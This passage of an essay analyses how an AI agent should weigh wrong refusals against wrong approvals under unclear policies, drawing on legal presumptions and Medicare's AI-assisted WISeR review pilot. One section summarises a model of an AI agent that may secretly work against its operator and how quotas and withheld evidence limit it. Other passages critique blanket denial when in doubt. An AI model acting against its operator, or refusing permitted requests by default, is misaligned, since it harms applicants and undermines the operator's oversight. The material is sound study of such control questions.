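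If the kettle clause is like this, there is no probability that approval is right until somebody rules on it. The useful questions are which rule would work best for future kettles and whether the agent is allowed to make it. Hart describes one way to handle such gaps, in which a legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" but holds back penalties until an administrative body has specified what is fair. A shop could similarly tell its agent not to refuse anyone under an unclear clause until a manager has ruled on it.

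Hart and Dworkin may disagree less about language than they seem to. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reads Hart as making mainly a policy argument about how people should apply rules, rather than an argument from the nature of words. Hart warns that freezing the meaning of a term settles future cases "in the dark". That warning could be sound even if a clever enough theory of interpretation always produced an answer.

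Clear wording doesn't guarantee a clear case either. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, asked what Hart would say about a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes the clear cases, and would largely have agreed with Hart about the borderline ones. The shop's equivalent might be a kettle that the customer has never boiled but has had engraved with her name. It is unused in the ordinary sense, but the shop can't resell it. An agent that looks for doubt only where a word is vague would refund it without hesitation.

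The choice between these views matters less when the operator can answer a question. Depending on the view, the operator's answer is evidence of the right reading, the ruling the agent was trying to predict, or the act that makes the rule. The calculations below use the prediction view because it is the easiest to check. On that view, the credence in a reading is the chance that the operator would choose it after proper thought.

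### One clause and 10,000 kettles

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 that one test is allowed and thinks it 90% likely that the customer boiled the kettle only once. Any further use disqualifies the kettle on both readings. The probability that her request qualifies is

p = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

With more readings, the agent would multiply its credence in each one by the chance that the facts satisfy it, then add the results. A false approval still costs $80 and a false denial $240, so the threshold is 0.25. If the agent can't ask anyone, it should approve, at an expected cost of 0.46 × $80 = $36.80.

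An agent that considers only the likelier reading would calculate p = 0.9. It would still approve, but it would miss a reason to ask. If a perfect reviewer costs $12 a case, the agent should escalate any request with p between 0.05 and 0.85, a range that includes 0.54 but not 0.9.

Suppose 10,000 customers make requests that look the same to the agent. The facts may differ, but every request depends on the same clause.

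| | Cost if one test is allowed | Cost if no test is allowed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | $80,000 | $800,000 | $368,000 |
| Deny all | $2,160,000 | $0 | $1,296,000 |
| Ask the operator about the clause, then decide | $80,000 | $0 | $48,000 |

If the operator allows a test, the agent approves everyone and wrongly refunds the 1,000 or so customers who used their kettles more than once. If the operator doesn't allow it, the agent refuses everyone and makes no errors. The expected cost is 0.6 × $80,000 = $48,000, so the answer is worth $320,000.

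Without the answer, approving everyone will cost the shop either about $80,000 or about $800,000, not the expected cost of $368,000. Errors of fact are much more predictable. If customers' habits are independent, the number who used their kettles more than once will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of such batches. In practice, factual errors average out only partly, because they can also share a cause. For example, the agent might mistake hard-water marks for heavy use in every photograph from the same town. But misreading the clause affects every case that depends on the clause.

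More experience with kettles doesn't help an agent interpret the policy's wording. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski makes a similar distinction in statistics between uncertainty that comes from having a small sample and "identification problems", which remain however large the sample grows. An agent that has processed a million returns may know a lot about how people use kettles without knowing any more about whether the shop permits a test.

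Asking what the clause means is therefore worth far more than asking about the facts of one case. If the agent could learn for certain how often one customer had boiled her kettle, the expected cost of her case would fall from $36.80 to $28.80, a saving of $8. Investigating all 10,000 customers would save $80,000 even if the investigations were free, while the answer about the clause is worth $320,000.

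Asking once about the clause is also better than sending every case to a reviewer. At $12 each, 10,000 reviews cost $120,000, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Asking leaves an expected cost of $48,000 plus the price of the question. Once the agent has the answer, it no longer needs case reviews, because each request is either 90% likely to qualify or certain not to.

The more cases a question affects, the surer the agent should also be before it stops asking. When the agent would otherwise approve, an answer saves $80 × (1 − c) per request, where c is its credence that a test is allowed. At a credence of 0.95, an agent that assesses each case separately won't ask a $12 question, because the answer saves only $4 per customer, but over 10,000 customers that comes to $40,000. If a considered answer costs $1,000 in a manager's and a lawyer's time, it pays for itself after 32 requests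 at a credence of 0.6 and after 250 at 0.95.

The operator's mistakes multiply in the same way. If a hurried manager gives the answer she would give on reflection only 90% of the time, the expected cost with her answer rises from $48,000 to $204,800, and asking her loses about half its value. It would be worth paying her to think longer. Her answer may also leave borderline cases open, such as the kettle with a faint water mark.

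### Fixed presumptions

Sometimes nobody can explain in time what a policy means. Courts often face this problem because the people who wrote a contract or statute may be dead, biased or in disagreement. One solution is a fixed presumption about which side should win if the text remains unclear.

*Contra proferentem* is the rule that courts should read unclear terms against whoever wrote them. Henry (2017), in *An Analysis of Interpretation of Insurance Contracts*, reports that 44 US states had adopted special rules for reading insurance contracts by June 2014. The strict version of contra proferentem decides against the drafter without considering any evidence from outside the contract. The argument runs as follows:

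1. The insurer chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones.
2. The customer had to take them or leave them.
3. Whoever controls the wording should pay when it is unclear, and will then write more clearly.
4. So if both sides offer a reasonable reading, the customer's should win.

A US appeals court put the third premise bluntly when it said that drafters can write "plans that reasonable people can understand or pay for ambiguity" (quoted in Boardman 2019, *The Unpredictability of Insurance Interpretation*). But Boardman (2006), in *Contra Proferentem*, argues that insurers often prefer to pay. Once courts have ruled on a clause, insurers know how courts will read it and can estimate what claims will cost. A clearer clause would not have been tested in court, so they keep the old one and adjust their premiums. Another appeals court complained about a personal-injury clause that had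 caused litigation across the country for thirty years. The wording still confuses customers, because they don't read the judgments that explain it.

This objection is weaker for a shop, which has no pooled claims data to protect and could quickly rewrite its kettle clause. The first premise is more doubtful, because if Hart is right, no drafter can foresee every case. But a shop that has left the clause unchanged after a hundred requests about test boils can't claim it didn't foresee them. Boardman describes courts taking a similar view of insurers that keep using notorious wording.

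The presumption also depends on what counts as "reasonable". If the agent has only 10% credence in the customer's reading, and the chance that she boiled the kettle once is still 90%, approving costs $72.80 on average and denying costs $21.60. Approving becomes cheaper only when that credence exceeds about 28%. If a "reasonable" reading is one with roughly that much credence, contra proferentem works well in the kettle case. It would be a poor rule for the payroll file, where a false approval does nine times as much harm as a false denial.

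Criminal law has a similar presumption called lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The two main reasons for it are that people should have fair warning of what the state will punish, and that elected legislatures should decide what is a crime. An unclear statute gives no fair warning, and a judge who stretched it to cover the defendant would in effect be creating a crime. Critics reply that hardly anyone reads criminal statutes, so even clear ones often give no real warning. American courts also tend to use lenity only after other methods of interpretation have failed, so it rarely decides a case.

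Lenity only partly supports the kettle customer, because refusing a refund is not a punishment. It applies better when an agent takes something away from people, such as by closing their accounts, reclaiming benefits or reporting them for fraud. A shop might reasonably refuse a refund under an unclear clause but still need a clear clause before it bans a customer for "abusing" returns.

Courts, however, generally put the burden of proof on the person making a claim, because that person wants to change the existing position and usually holds the evidence, and because otherwise anyone could make claims freely. These are good reasons to ask the customer for a receipt and a photograph. But they don't help settle what the clause means, because if anyone has special evidence of what the shop meant, the shop does, not the customer.

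Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, objects more broadly to officials' common practice of keeping an existing treatment unless there is considerable evidence that a new one is better. This practice gives more weight to wrongly adopting the new treatment than to wrongly keeping the old one, and Manski sees "no intrinsic reason" for it. An operator that places the burden of proof on applicants also weights the errors unequally, and has to justify this by the harm that each error does.

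The strictest presumption is to deny whenever in doubt. The argument for it is roughly this:

1. The agent has only the authority that the policy gives it.
2. An unclear clause gives it no clear authority to approve.
3. A refusal leaves things as they were, and the applicant can appeal.
4. So the agent should refuse.

Dworkin mentions a comparable principle for statutes, under which vague language changes the earlier law only as far as its "indisputable core" justifies. He doesn't find the principle attractive, but uses it to show that a vague statute can still have a definite effect.

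The second premise supports the opposite conclusion equally well, because an unclear clause also gives the agent no clear authority to refuse. Suppose one policy says "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days" and another says "Customers may return any goods within 30 days, except used goods." The two seem to mean the same thing. But if the agent applies only the clear core of each provision, it refuses a refund for the test-boiled kettle under the first policy and grants one under the second. Whether the customer gets the $80 back shouldn't depend on that difference in wording.

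The third premise is also doubtful, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. For the 10,000 kettles, denying everyone would cost an expected $1,296,000, about three and a half times the cost of approving everyone. The presumption makes more sense for the payroll file, where the agent should be 90% sure before it approves.

An agent told to deny "when in doubt" must still decide how much doubt is enough, and different agents may choose very different thresholds. Dworkin discusses a similar objection, that people applying the conservative principle may be unsure whether a case falls inside the clear core. He thinks the objection fails logically but accepts that the difficulty can arise in practice.

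Presumptions do have practical advantages, since staff can apply them without estimating probabilities and applicants can predict the result. An operator could choose one for each kind of decision, perhaps approving small refunds and denying access to sensitive files when the policy is unclear. If the operator chose each presumption by comparing the harm from false approvals and false denials, this would give much of the benefit of making that comparison case by case.

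### Minimax regret

Some people will reject the 60% altogether. If Hart is right, it may not measure anything. An agent that has never seen a ruling on a similar clause also has no track record to support it. Manski recommends considering other methods when decision-makers can list the possibilities but don't find it credible to attach probabilities to them. One is *minimax regret*. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been, and minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

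To keep the figures simple, suppose that all 10,000 customers certainly boiled their kettles once. The agent approves a share z of the requests. If the policy allows a test, the average regret per request is 240(1 − z), because the agent wrongly refuses the rest. If it doesn't, the average regret is 80z. Raising z reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

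240(1 − z) = 80z

z = 240 / 320 = 0.75

The agent should therefore approve 75% of the requests, chosen at random, and refuse the other 25%.

| Share approved | Loss if one test is allowed | Loss if no test is allowed | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 75% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 0% | $2,400,000 | $0 | $2,400,000 |

Manski calls this diversification and compares it to dividing savings between stocks and bonds. In another example, a fatal disease called "x-pox" infects a whole community. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but they don't know which, and giving both to the same person is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment will save either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the community will certainly save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

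Minimax regret ignores how plausible each reading is. Suppose it is 99% likely that the shop allows a test. Approving everyone would then have an expected cost of only $8,000, but an agent using minimax regret would still refuse a quarter of the customers and lose $600,000. Leaving such an unlikely reading off the list would avoid this, and Manski does say that the list of possibilities should be credible. But somebody then has to decide which readings are plausible enough to include, and that judgment looks a lot like a rough credence.

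In Manski's examples, diversification also helps show which treatment works, because different people receive different ones. In one illustration, a school district starts with 32.5% of its students in a new programme and gradually raises the share to 100% as good results come in. That advantage mostly disappears here. By giving refunds at random, the shop would learn something about the effects of refusing them, such as how many refused customers complain or shop elsewhere. It wouldn't learn what the clause means, except perhaps when a refused customer appealed and a manager had to rule. The shop could get that ruling more easily by asking for it at the start.

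### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two neighbours buy the same kettle, boil it once and return it on the same day. One gets an $80 refund and the other gets nothing, and the only explanation the shop can offer is a random draw.

Manski accepts that diversification conflicts with one form of equality. The neighbours are equal beforehand, because each has a 75% chance of a refund, but not afterwards. Democracies usually also want equality afterwards, so people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same tax. Exceptions include random tax audits, jury service and the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War. But those lotteries mostly share out burdens that the state doesn't need to place on everyone. The shop has no comparable reason to refund one neighbour and refuse the other.

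Contract law also favours equal treatment. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, courts should, where reasonable, read standard terms as "treating alike all those similarly situated" (Boardman 2006). If the clause has one meaning for both neighbours, the agent will treat one of them wrongly. Over 10,000 requests, it will make either 2,500 false denials or 7,500 false approvals. Customers may also discover the lottery, and if each new request gets a new draw, someone who applies twice has a 94% chance of a refund.

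The conflict is easy to resolve in this example. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) considers planners who must give everyone the same treatment because of laws or norms. Minimax regret then selects the option that at least half of the people would have received under diversification, so the agent should approve every kettle. This raises the largest possible loss from $600,000 to $800,000, or by $20 a request. For anyone who accepts the 60% credence, approving everyone has an expected cost of $32 a request, compared with $60 for the lottery.

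A partial refund might spread the risk without a lottery. If the shop gave every customer 75% of the price, and the harm from each error were proportional to the money involved, its largest loss would again be $60 a request. But a customer who gets $60 back instead of $80 might be as annoyed as one who gets nothing, and might take her business elsewhere. This approach also doesn't work for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to open a payroll file.

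If the agent treats everyone equally but chooses the wrong reading, it is wrong about everyone. It should therefore record which decisions depended on the unclear clause and which reading it used. If a manager later rules that one test is allowed, the shop can then find and pay the customers it refused, including those who never appealed.

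## Who decides how much each error counts

The approval threshold for the kettle is 0.25 if the shop counts the customer's lost $80 and 0.5 if it counts only its own money. Both calculations are correct, so somebody has to decide whose losses count. The shop is the obvious candidate, but the policy's author, the customers, a regulator and the company that built the model also have some claim to decide. If nobody does, the agent decides by default.

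### The case for the operator

An operator usually knows its business better than anyone else. A shop, for example, knows what a returned kettle sells for, how many customers stop coming after a refusal, and which excuses have become common. It pays for false approvals, and it answers to its customers and owners for the results. It can also quickly change a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

One organisation may write the policy while another runs the agent, as when a franchisee's agent applies a returns policy written by the chain's head office. Head office can explain what "unused condition" was meant to achieve, but it may not know how much a mistake costs each branch. A branch that serves mostly tourists may lose much less trade from a wrongful refusal than one that serves mostly regulars.

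Applicants suffer most from false denials, but a customer who is already asking for a refund is a poor judge of how strict the shop should be. She wants the money whether her kettle is spotless or worn out. Customers might weigh the two errors more evenly before they buy anything, because the shop will probably recover the cost of undeserved refunds through higher prices. However, few shops have a way to ask them at that point.

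A regulator can represent those customers, and it can hold every shop to the same minimum so that others can't undercut a fair one. But it knows little about kettles and changes its rules slowly. It may also have its own reasons to prefer one error, especially if it pays the claims.

The developer sells the same model to the shop, whose approval threshold is 0.25, and to the firm with the payroll file, whose threshold is 0.9. If the developer set the threshold at 0.5 for every customer, the agent would refuse the kettle request that is 48% likely to qualify, which it should approve. It would also open the payroll file for an employee who is 75% likely to be entitled to see it, at an expected cost of $225, compared with $75 for refusing.

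Developers can still set outer limits. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both let operators restrict what a model does, limit how far operators can use it against the people it talks to, and treat needless refusal as a drawback. But neither company can know how much a wrong refusal costs a particular shop. A general instruction to be cautious doesn't help either, since it doesn't specify whether to protect the shop's money or the customer's.

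The agent has the weakest claim to decide the weighting. Its implicit threshold is a by-product of training for other purposes, and could change when the developer updates the model. Nobody chose that threshold, so nobody can give the customer a reason for it, and the agent doesn't bear the loss from either error. An agent that has handled thousands of returns might well estimate the lost trade better than a manager can. That is a good reason to ask it for an estimate, but the estimate doesn't settle whether the customer's $80 should count.

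### When a wrong refusal pays

The operator's knowledge is a good reason to let it choose, but it shouldn't choose alone because of its incentives. Counting only its own money, the original shop still loses $80 on each wrong refusal, because the lost trade outweighs the refund it keeps. If the shop were in an airport, where most customers will never return anyway, a wrong refusal might lose it only $10 in trade. It would then gain $70 from each wrong refusal, so on the same accounting it should refuse everybody, including customers who certainly qualify.

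Letting operators decide how much each error counts is safest when customers can recognise a bad decision and go elsewhere. It is much riskier when they can't, and the people harmed then have a strong claim to some say in how much that harm counts.

A British shop need not offer refunds for a change of mind. Once it promises them, though, the promise seems to bar it from refusing everyone it has doubts about, because some customers bought goods relying on it. If the shop promises refunds for unused goods but its agent demands 95% certainty before paying, it is keeping a narrower promise than the one customers read. It could fix this by publishing the stricter rule. A body that administers a legal benefit can't do the same, because it has no right to narrow the benefit.

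Considering who an error would harm doesn't always favour approval. When an agent opens the payroll file for the wrong person, it exposes the salaries of colleagues who aren't part of the conversation. In medicine, a false approval can harm the applicant. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that requiring approval for procedures without clear evidence of benefit can protect patients from side effects as well as save money.

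### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is testing an arrangement in which different bodies write the rules, apply them and bear the consequences of errors. In traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. They send the bill afterwards to a regional contractor, which processes it under Medicare's coverage rules.

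On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. One private company in each state reviews requests for these services, and CMS encourages the companies to use AI.

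A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the company says no, the regional contractor has to deny the claim. The doctor can resubmit an advance request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A denied claim can be appealed.

CMS pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. It pays the WISeR companies a share of Medicare's savings, which it calculates from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the share at up to 20%.

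CMS also requires a licensed clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). Poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce a company's pay, but only by 5–10%, according to records EFF obtained by suing CMS.

To see how strong these safeguards are, suppose a procedure costs $1,000, the company's share is 20%, and a quarter of wrongly refused patients eventually get the denial reversed. The company earns nothing from an approval and $200 from a denial that stands, so a wrong denial earns it 0.75 × $200 = $150 on average. A 10% cut for poor quality would still leave $135.

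If every wrongly refused patient appealed and won, a wrong denial would leave the company no better or worse off than an approval, apart from the cost of handling the appeal. To make wrong denials unprofitable at the assumed reversal rate, CMS would have to charge the company more than $600 for each reversal, on top of withholding the fee. The company's pay favors denial, though it need not determine what reviewers do, because they have professional duties and a company that denies recklessly could lose its contract.

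In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the pilot at the request of four senators. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), GAO considered whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before it took effect. The health department, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance and that WISeR left the rules on coverage and payment unchanged.

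GAO disagreed. It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims from the regional contractors to the companies. The contractors still issue the approvals and denials, but they must follow the companies' decisions. GAO reasoned that new reviewers, with new technology and a reason to reduce payments, could reach different results under the same coverage rules. One would expect this if the rules leave room for doubt and each reviewer has its own threshold. GAO did not find that any denials were wrong, and it said the pilot's effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

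The first months went badly, and CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October. As Hanson reports, CMS told Genzeon in New Jersey that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old, when the limit was three days. It told Zyter in Arizona that no decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients. It threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer in Ohio, whose online portal had missed an extended deadline. It told Virtix Health in Washington that doctors had complained about blank or incomplete letters, and that there were "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance.

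Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed the short time it had to start and said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. The released records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, on Virtix Health's website, says that AI can approve requests but can't deny them, and that a physician reviews every denial.

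CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix, citing its failure to meet the 72-hour deadline for decisions, according to *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a client note from the law firm Parker Poe. A regulator can confirm a missed deadline from timestamps, but must reread the medical files to check a suspicious pattern of denials.

EFF also found that two of the companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the reviewer in Washington, had denied more than it approved. Innovaccer, the reviewer in Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Ohio's planned approval threshold was therefore zero. The requests in the two states may have differed, but CMS surely didn't intend the threshold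 to depend on whether a reviewer's software was finished.

One argument for letting the operator decide was that it is accountable for results, but in WISeR it is hard to say who is. When Think Global Health asked the companies about their decisions for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, said that CMS was better placed to discuss denial rates. Cohere Health, which covers Texas, also referred questions to CMS. But CMS had not released comprehensive data by June, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026).

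Congress could settle the matter but hasn't. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill containing it stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR.

### How many denials were wrong?

To judge from a denial rate whether a company is making false denials, we need to know what share of requests qualify. Suppose a company denies 600 of 1,000 requests. If 600 of the requests qualify, at least 200 of the denials must be wrong. If only 400 qualify, there may be no false denials at all. A low denial rate isn't reassuring by itself either, because a company that denies only 50 requests could be wrong about all 50.

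CMS and the doctors who submit the requests disagree about what share of them qualifies. CMS chose these services because it suspects that many of them are wasteful, while the doctors presumably think their own patients need them. Missing paperwork makes it even harder to count how many requests qualify. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan, a reviewer may be right that the file doesn't support the injection, but the denial is still false if the patient meets the coverage rules.

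The approval rate can affect later decisions even though nobody knows how many approvals were right. WISeR now exempts doctors and other providers from review for a year if the reviewers approve at least 80% of their requests, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). This spares reliable doctors a lot of paperwork. But if a strict reviewer wrongly denies a quarter of a careful doctor's requests, and the doctor never gets those denials reversed, her approval rate is 75%. She misses the exemption and faces more reviews by the same reviewer.

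The first evidence about what happened to patients' treatment came in October 2026, in a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used a database of more than 300 million patient records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with those in the rest of the country. The comparison covered the two years before the launch and the six months after.

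Relative to the trend elsewhere, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other services under review fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but then left out showed no significant change, so an unrelated change in the pilot states is unlikely to have caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell only from 21% to 18%. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggests that doctors "may be adapting rapidly to the new system".

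The study is good evidence that WISeR reduced treatment, but Neprash says it can't show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Suppose doctors used to give 100 injections, 30 of them unnecessary, and now give 85. The 15 missing injections could all come from the 30 unnecessary ones, or all from the 70 that patients needed. Some of the patients who went without an injection may never have received a denial. Their doctors may have decided not to request approval, or the patients may still have been waiting when the study ended.

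Measuring lower use can also miss real harm. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who learned at his clinic in February that his usual back injection now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, after 10 hours on the road. His request would count as an approval and his injection as treatment received, so neither the denial rate nor a yearly total would reflect how the delay affected him. Delays seem to have been common. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

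Total spending would be an even worse guide. Skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, account for most of Medicare's spending on the services in WISeR. CMS cut what it pays for them nationwide on the day the pilot began, and expected spending on them to fall by nearly 90% in 2026, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denied cases to count the false denials, as federal inspectors have done for private Medicare plans. They would need to sample approvals too, because a company could eliminate false denials by approving everything.

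### Discretion within limits

If no one should have full discretion, the operator could decide how much each error counts within limits set by law. Many existing limits concern procedure. According to *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026), Washington, Texas and Arizona, all WISeR states, had laws in force by early 2026 that prevent AI alone from denying a request on grounds of medical necessity. Similarly, WISeR allows AI to approve a request by itself but requires a clinician to confirm a denial.

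The 1,000-request example shows when this is a good idea. Suppose a person reviews all 125 of the agent's denials, at $12 per review, and 45 of the denials are wrong. The table compares a careful reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, with a careless one, who overturns one denial in ten regardless of merit. The costs in the table include the cost of the reviews.

| | False denials | False approvals | Total cost if A = $80, D = $240 | Total cost if A = $900, D = $100 |
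|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 45 | 20 | $12,400 | $22,500 |
| Careful review of denials | 4.5 | 28 | $4,820 | $27,150 |
| Careless review of denials | 40.5 | 28 | $13,460 | $30,750 |

When errors are weighted as in the kettle case, careful review of denials cuts the total by more than 60%. With the payroll weights, it raises the total, because the reviewer mistakenly gives eight more people access to the file. The payroll agent should have its approvals checked instead. Stricter procedure for denials therefore makes sense in health care, where a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain for months, but it shouldn't apply to every decision an agent makes.

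Careless review is worse than no review for both false approvals and false denials. EFF points out that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and WISeR clinicians work for companies that earn money from denials. So a law that only requires a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a second opinion. Hiding the AI's recommendation until clinicians have reached their own view would help, as would having someone other than the company pay them.

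Even a careful reviewer may apply the wrong threshold. If a company tells its clinicians to refuse any request with the slightest gap in the evidence, they will confirm most of the AI's denials by following instructions. Procedural rules can reduce mistakes in applying a threshold, but they don't prevent the company from choosing a bad one.

The law could instead set which costs go into the threshold. For example, a rule could require operators to count the applicant's loss in full and forbid them to count wrongly kept money as a saving. For the airport shop, D would be the customer's $80 plus the $10 in lost trade, or $90. Its threshold would be 80 / (80 + 90) = 0.47, and it could no longer justify refusing everyone. The original shop loses more trade from each refusal, so its threshold would stay at 0.25. The regulator would not need to know about kettles, and each shop could still use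 what it knows about its own customers.

This rule is harder to apply to pain or lost sleep, which have no agreed price. For such harms, a regulator could limit the threshold directly, for example by forbidding an operator to refuse anyone who is more likely than not to qualify. The operator would then have to treat a false denial as at least as bad as a false approval. That limit might suit medical claims but would be far too lenient for payroll files, so it would have to depend on the type of decision.

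Of these arrangements, letting operators decide how much each error counts, within set limits, looks the most defensible. It uses the operator's knowledge and removes the operator's reason to ignore the applicant's losses. It also gives an agent a reasonable way to interpret an operator's silence. A shop that hasn't said how much wrong refusals should count probably doesn't want its agent to treat the money they save as a gain.

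### When the agent may have other aims

Deciding how much each error counts achieves little if the agent doesn't act on that decision. An operator often can't check an agent's reasoning case by case, but can count its approvals. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies what such counting can achieve when the AI might be working against the person who delegates to it.

Their model describes a doctor's choice to treat or not, but it also fits an AI's choice to approve or deny requests. The operator gains 1 from each correct approval, loses 1 from each false one and gets 0 from a denial. The operator knows what share of each group of requests qualifies, but not which ones. The AI can better tell which requests qualify, and its goals are either the same as the operator's or the exact opposite. The operator can fix how many requests the AI approves in each group and limit what information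 the AI sees.

Suppose 400 of 900 requests qualify and the operator fixes the number of approvals at 400. A loyal agent approves the 400 that qualify, for a gain of 400. A hostile agent approves 400 of the 500 that don't, for a loss of 400. Cutting the number of approvals to 200 reduces both figures to 200. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI has unrestricted information, an operator who adjusts the number of approvals can at best reduce the worst-case loss by one unit for each unit of best-case gain given up.

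Restricting the agent's information can improve the operator's odds. Suppose the operator gives the agent only evidence that can show some requests certainly qualify but never lowers a request's chance of qualifying below one third. The operator also fixes the number of approvals at 150. A loyal agent can still gain up to 150. A hostile agent can no longer find requests that are sure to fail, so at worst 50 of its 150 approvals qualify and 100 don't, for a loss of 50. The operator now risks losing 1 for every 3 it might gain.

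An operator should decide what evidence to withhold from its agent based on whether most requests in the group qualify. If most don't, the agent should see evidence that can prove a request valid, and the operator may want to withhold evidence that can prove it invalid. For example, a shop might show the agent whether a kettle's factory seal is intact but withhold a detailed wear score. If most requests do qualify, the advice reverses. Withholding evidence also deprives a loyal agent of useful information, so an operator that trusts its agent should withhold less.

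Fudenberg and Liang also find that a wary operator should rely on the AI first in groups where the share that qualifies is close to the approval threshold, because the operator can protect itself best there. When the two errors count differently, their threshold is the same A / (A + D) as before. The model takes these weights as given, so it can help an operator enforce a weighting but not decide whose weighting to use.

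A real agent, or a WISeR company, is more likely to lean towards denial than to be completely hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partly aligned agents to future work. A fixed number of approvals might work better on them than on the hostile agent in the model, because an agent that merely likes to deny can't deny more requests than the quota allows. But the quota has to match the number of requests that qualify. If a shop requires 900 approvals per 1,000 requests and the number that qualify falls to 500, even a fully aligned agent has to make 400 false approvals.

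## Finding out what the operator wants

An agent can follow an operator's view of how much each error counts only if the operator states it, and few do. A returns policy usually lists who qualifies without specifying how many honest customers the shop would turn away to prevent one false approval. Human clerks could manage without that number because they learned from their manager's reactions which mistakes annoyed her. Writing the number down can also embarrass a shop, since few would want customers to read it.

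Operators often can't give a number for how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, interviewed ten people about errors in cancer diagnosis. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

Telling the agent to "be accurate" doesn't help, because an agent that tries to make as few errors as possible treats a wrong refund and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, find the same fault in conventional tools for predicting crime. Those tools treat all errors alike, even though many of the people involved think releasing a violent offender is far worse than detaining a harmless one.

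An instruction to "be careful" is no better. Courts have long relied on similarly vague wording, with poor results. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) report that lawyers and laypeople differ widely in how they understand "reasonable doubt", so one defendant may go to prison on evidence that would acquit another. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* found that judges also attach very different percentages to standards such as "probable cause".

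Some guides offer ready-made ratios. For approving manufacturing processes, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) suggests treating a false approval as at least 20 times as bad as a false rejection for safety-critical parts, and often 5 to 10 times as bad for consumer products. The kettle shop's ratio is 1:3, so even the consumer range would be badly wrong for it.

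An agent should therefore check whether it knows the costs of both errors before it decides. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives models an exercise in which they must state whether the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, both or neither is missing. If a cost is missing, the agent or its developer can find it out in several ways.

### Asking for a number

The most direct question to ask the operator is how many false denials they would accept to prevent one false approval. The owner of the payroll file, for example, would say nine. Asking is quick and requires no data.

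However, this question assumes that false approvals are worse. The kettle manager's true answer would be "a third of one", which hardly anybody would say. *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023) reports that critics made a similar objection to surveys that asked how many guilty people respondents would acquit to save one innocent person. It is better to ask first which error is worse, and then how many of the milder errors would be as bad as one of the worse ones.

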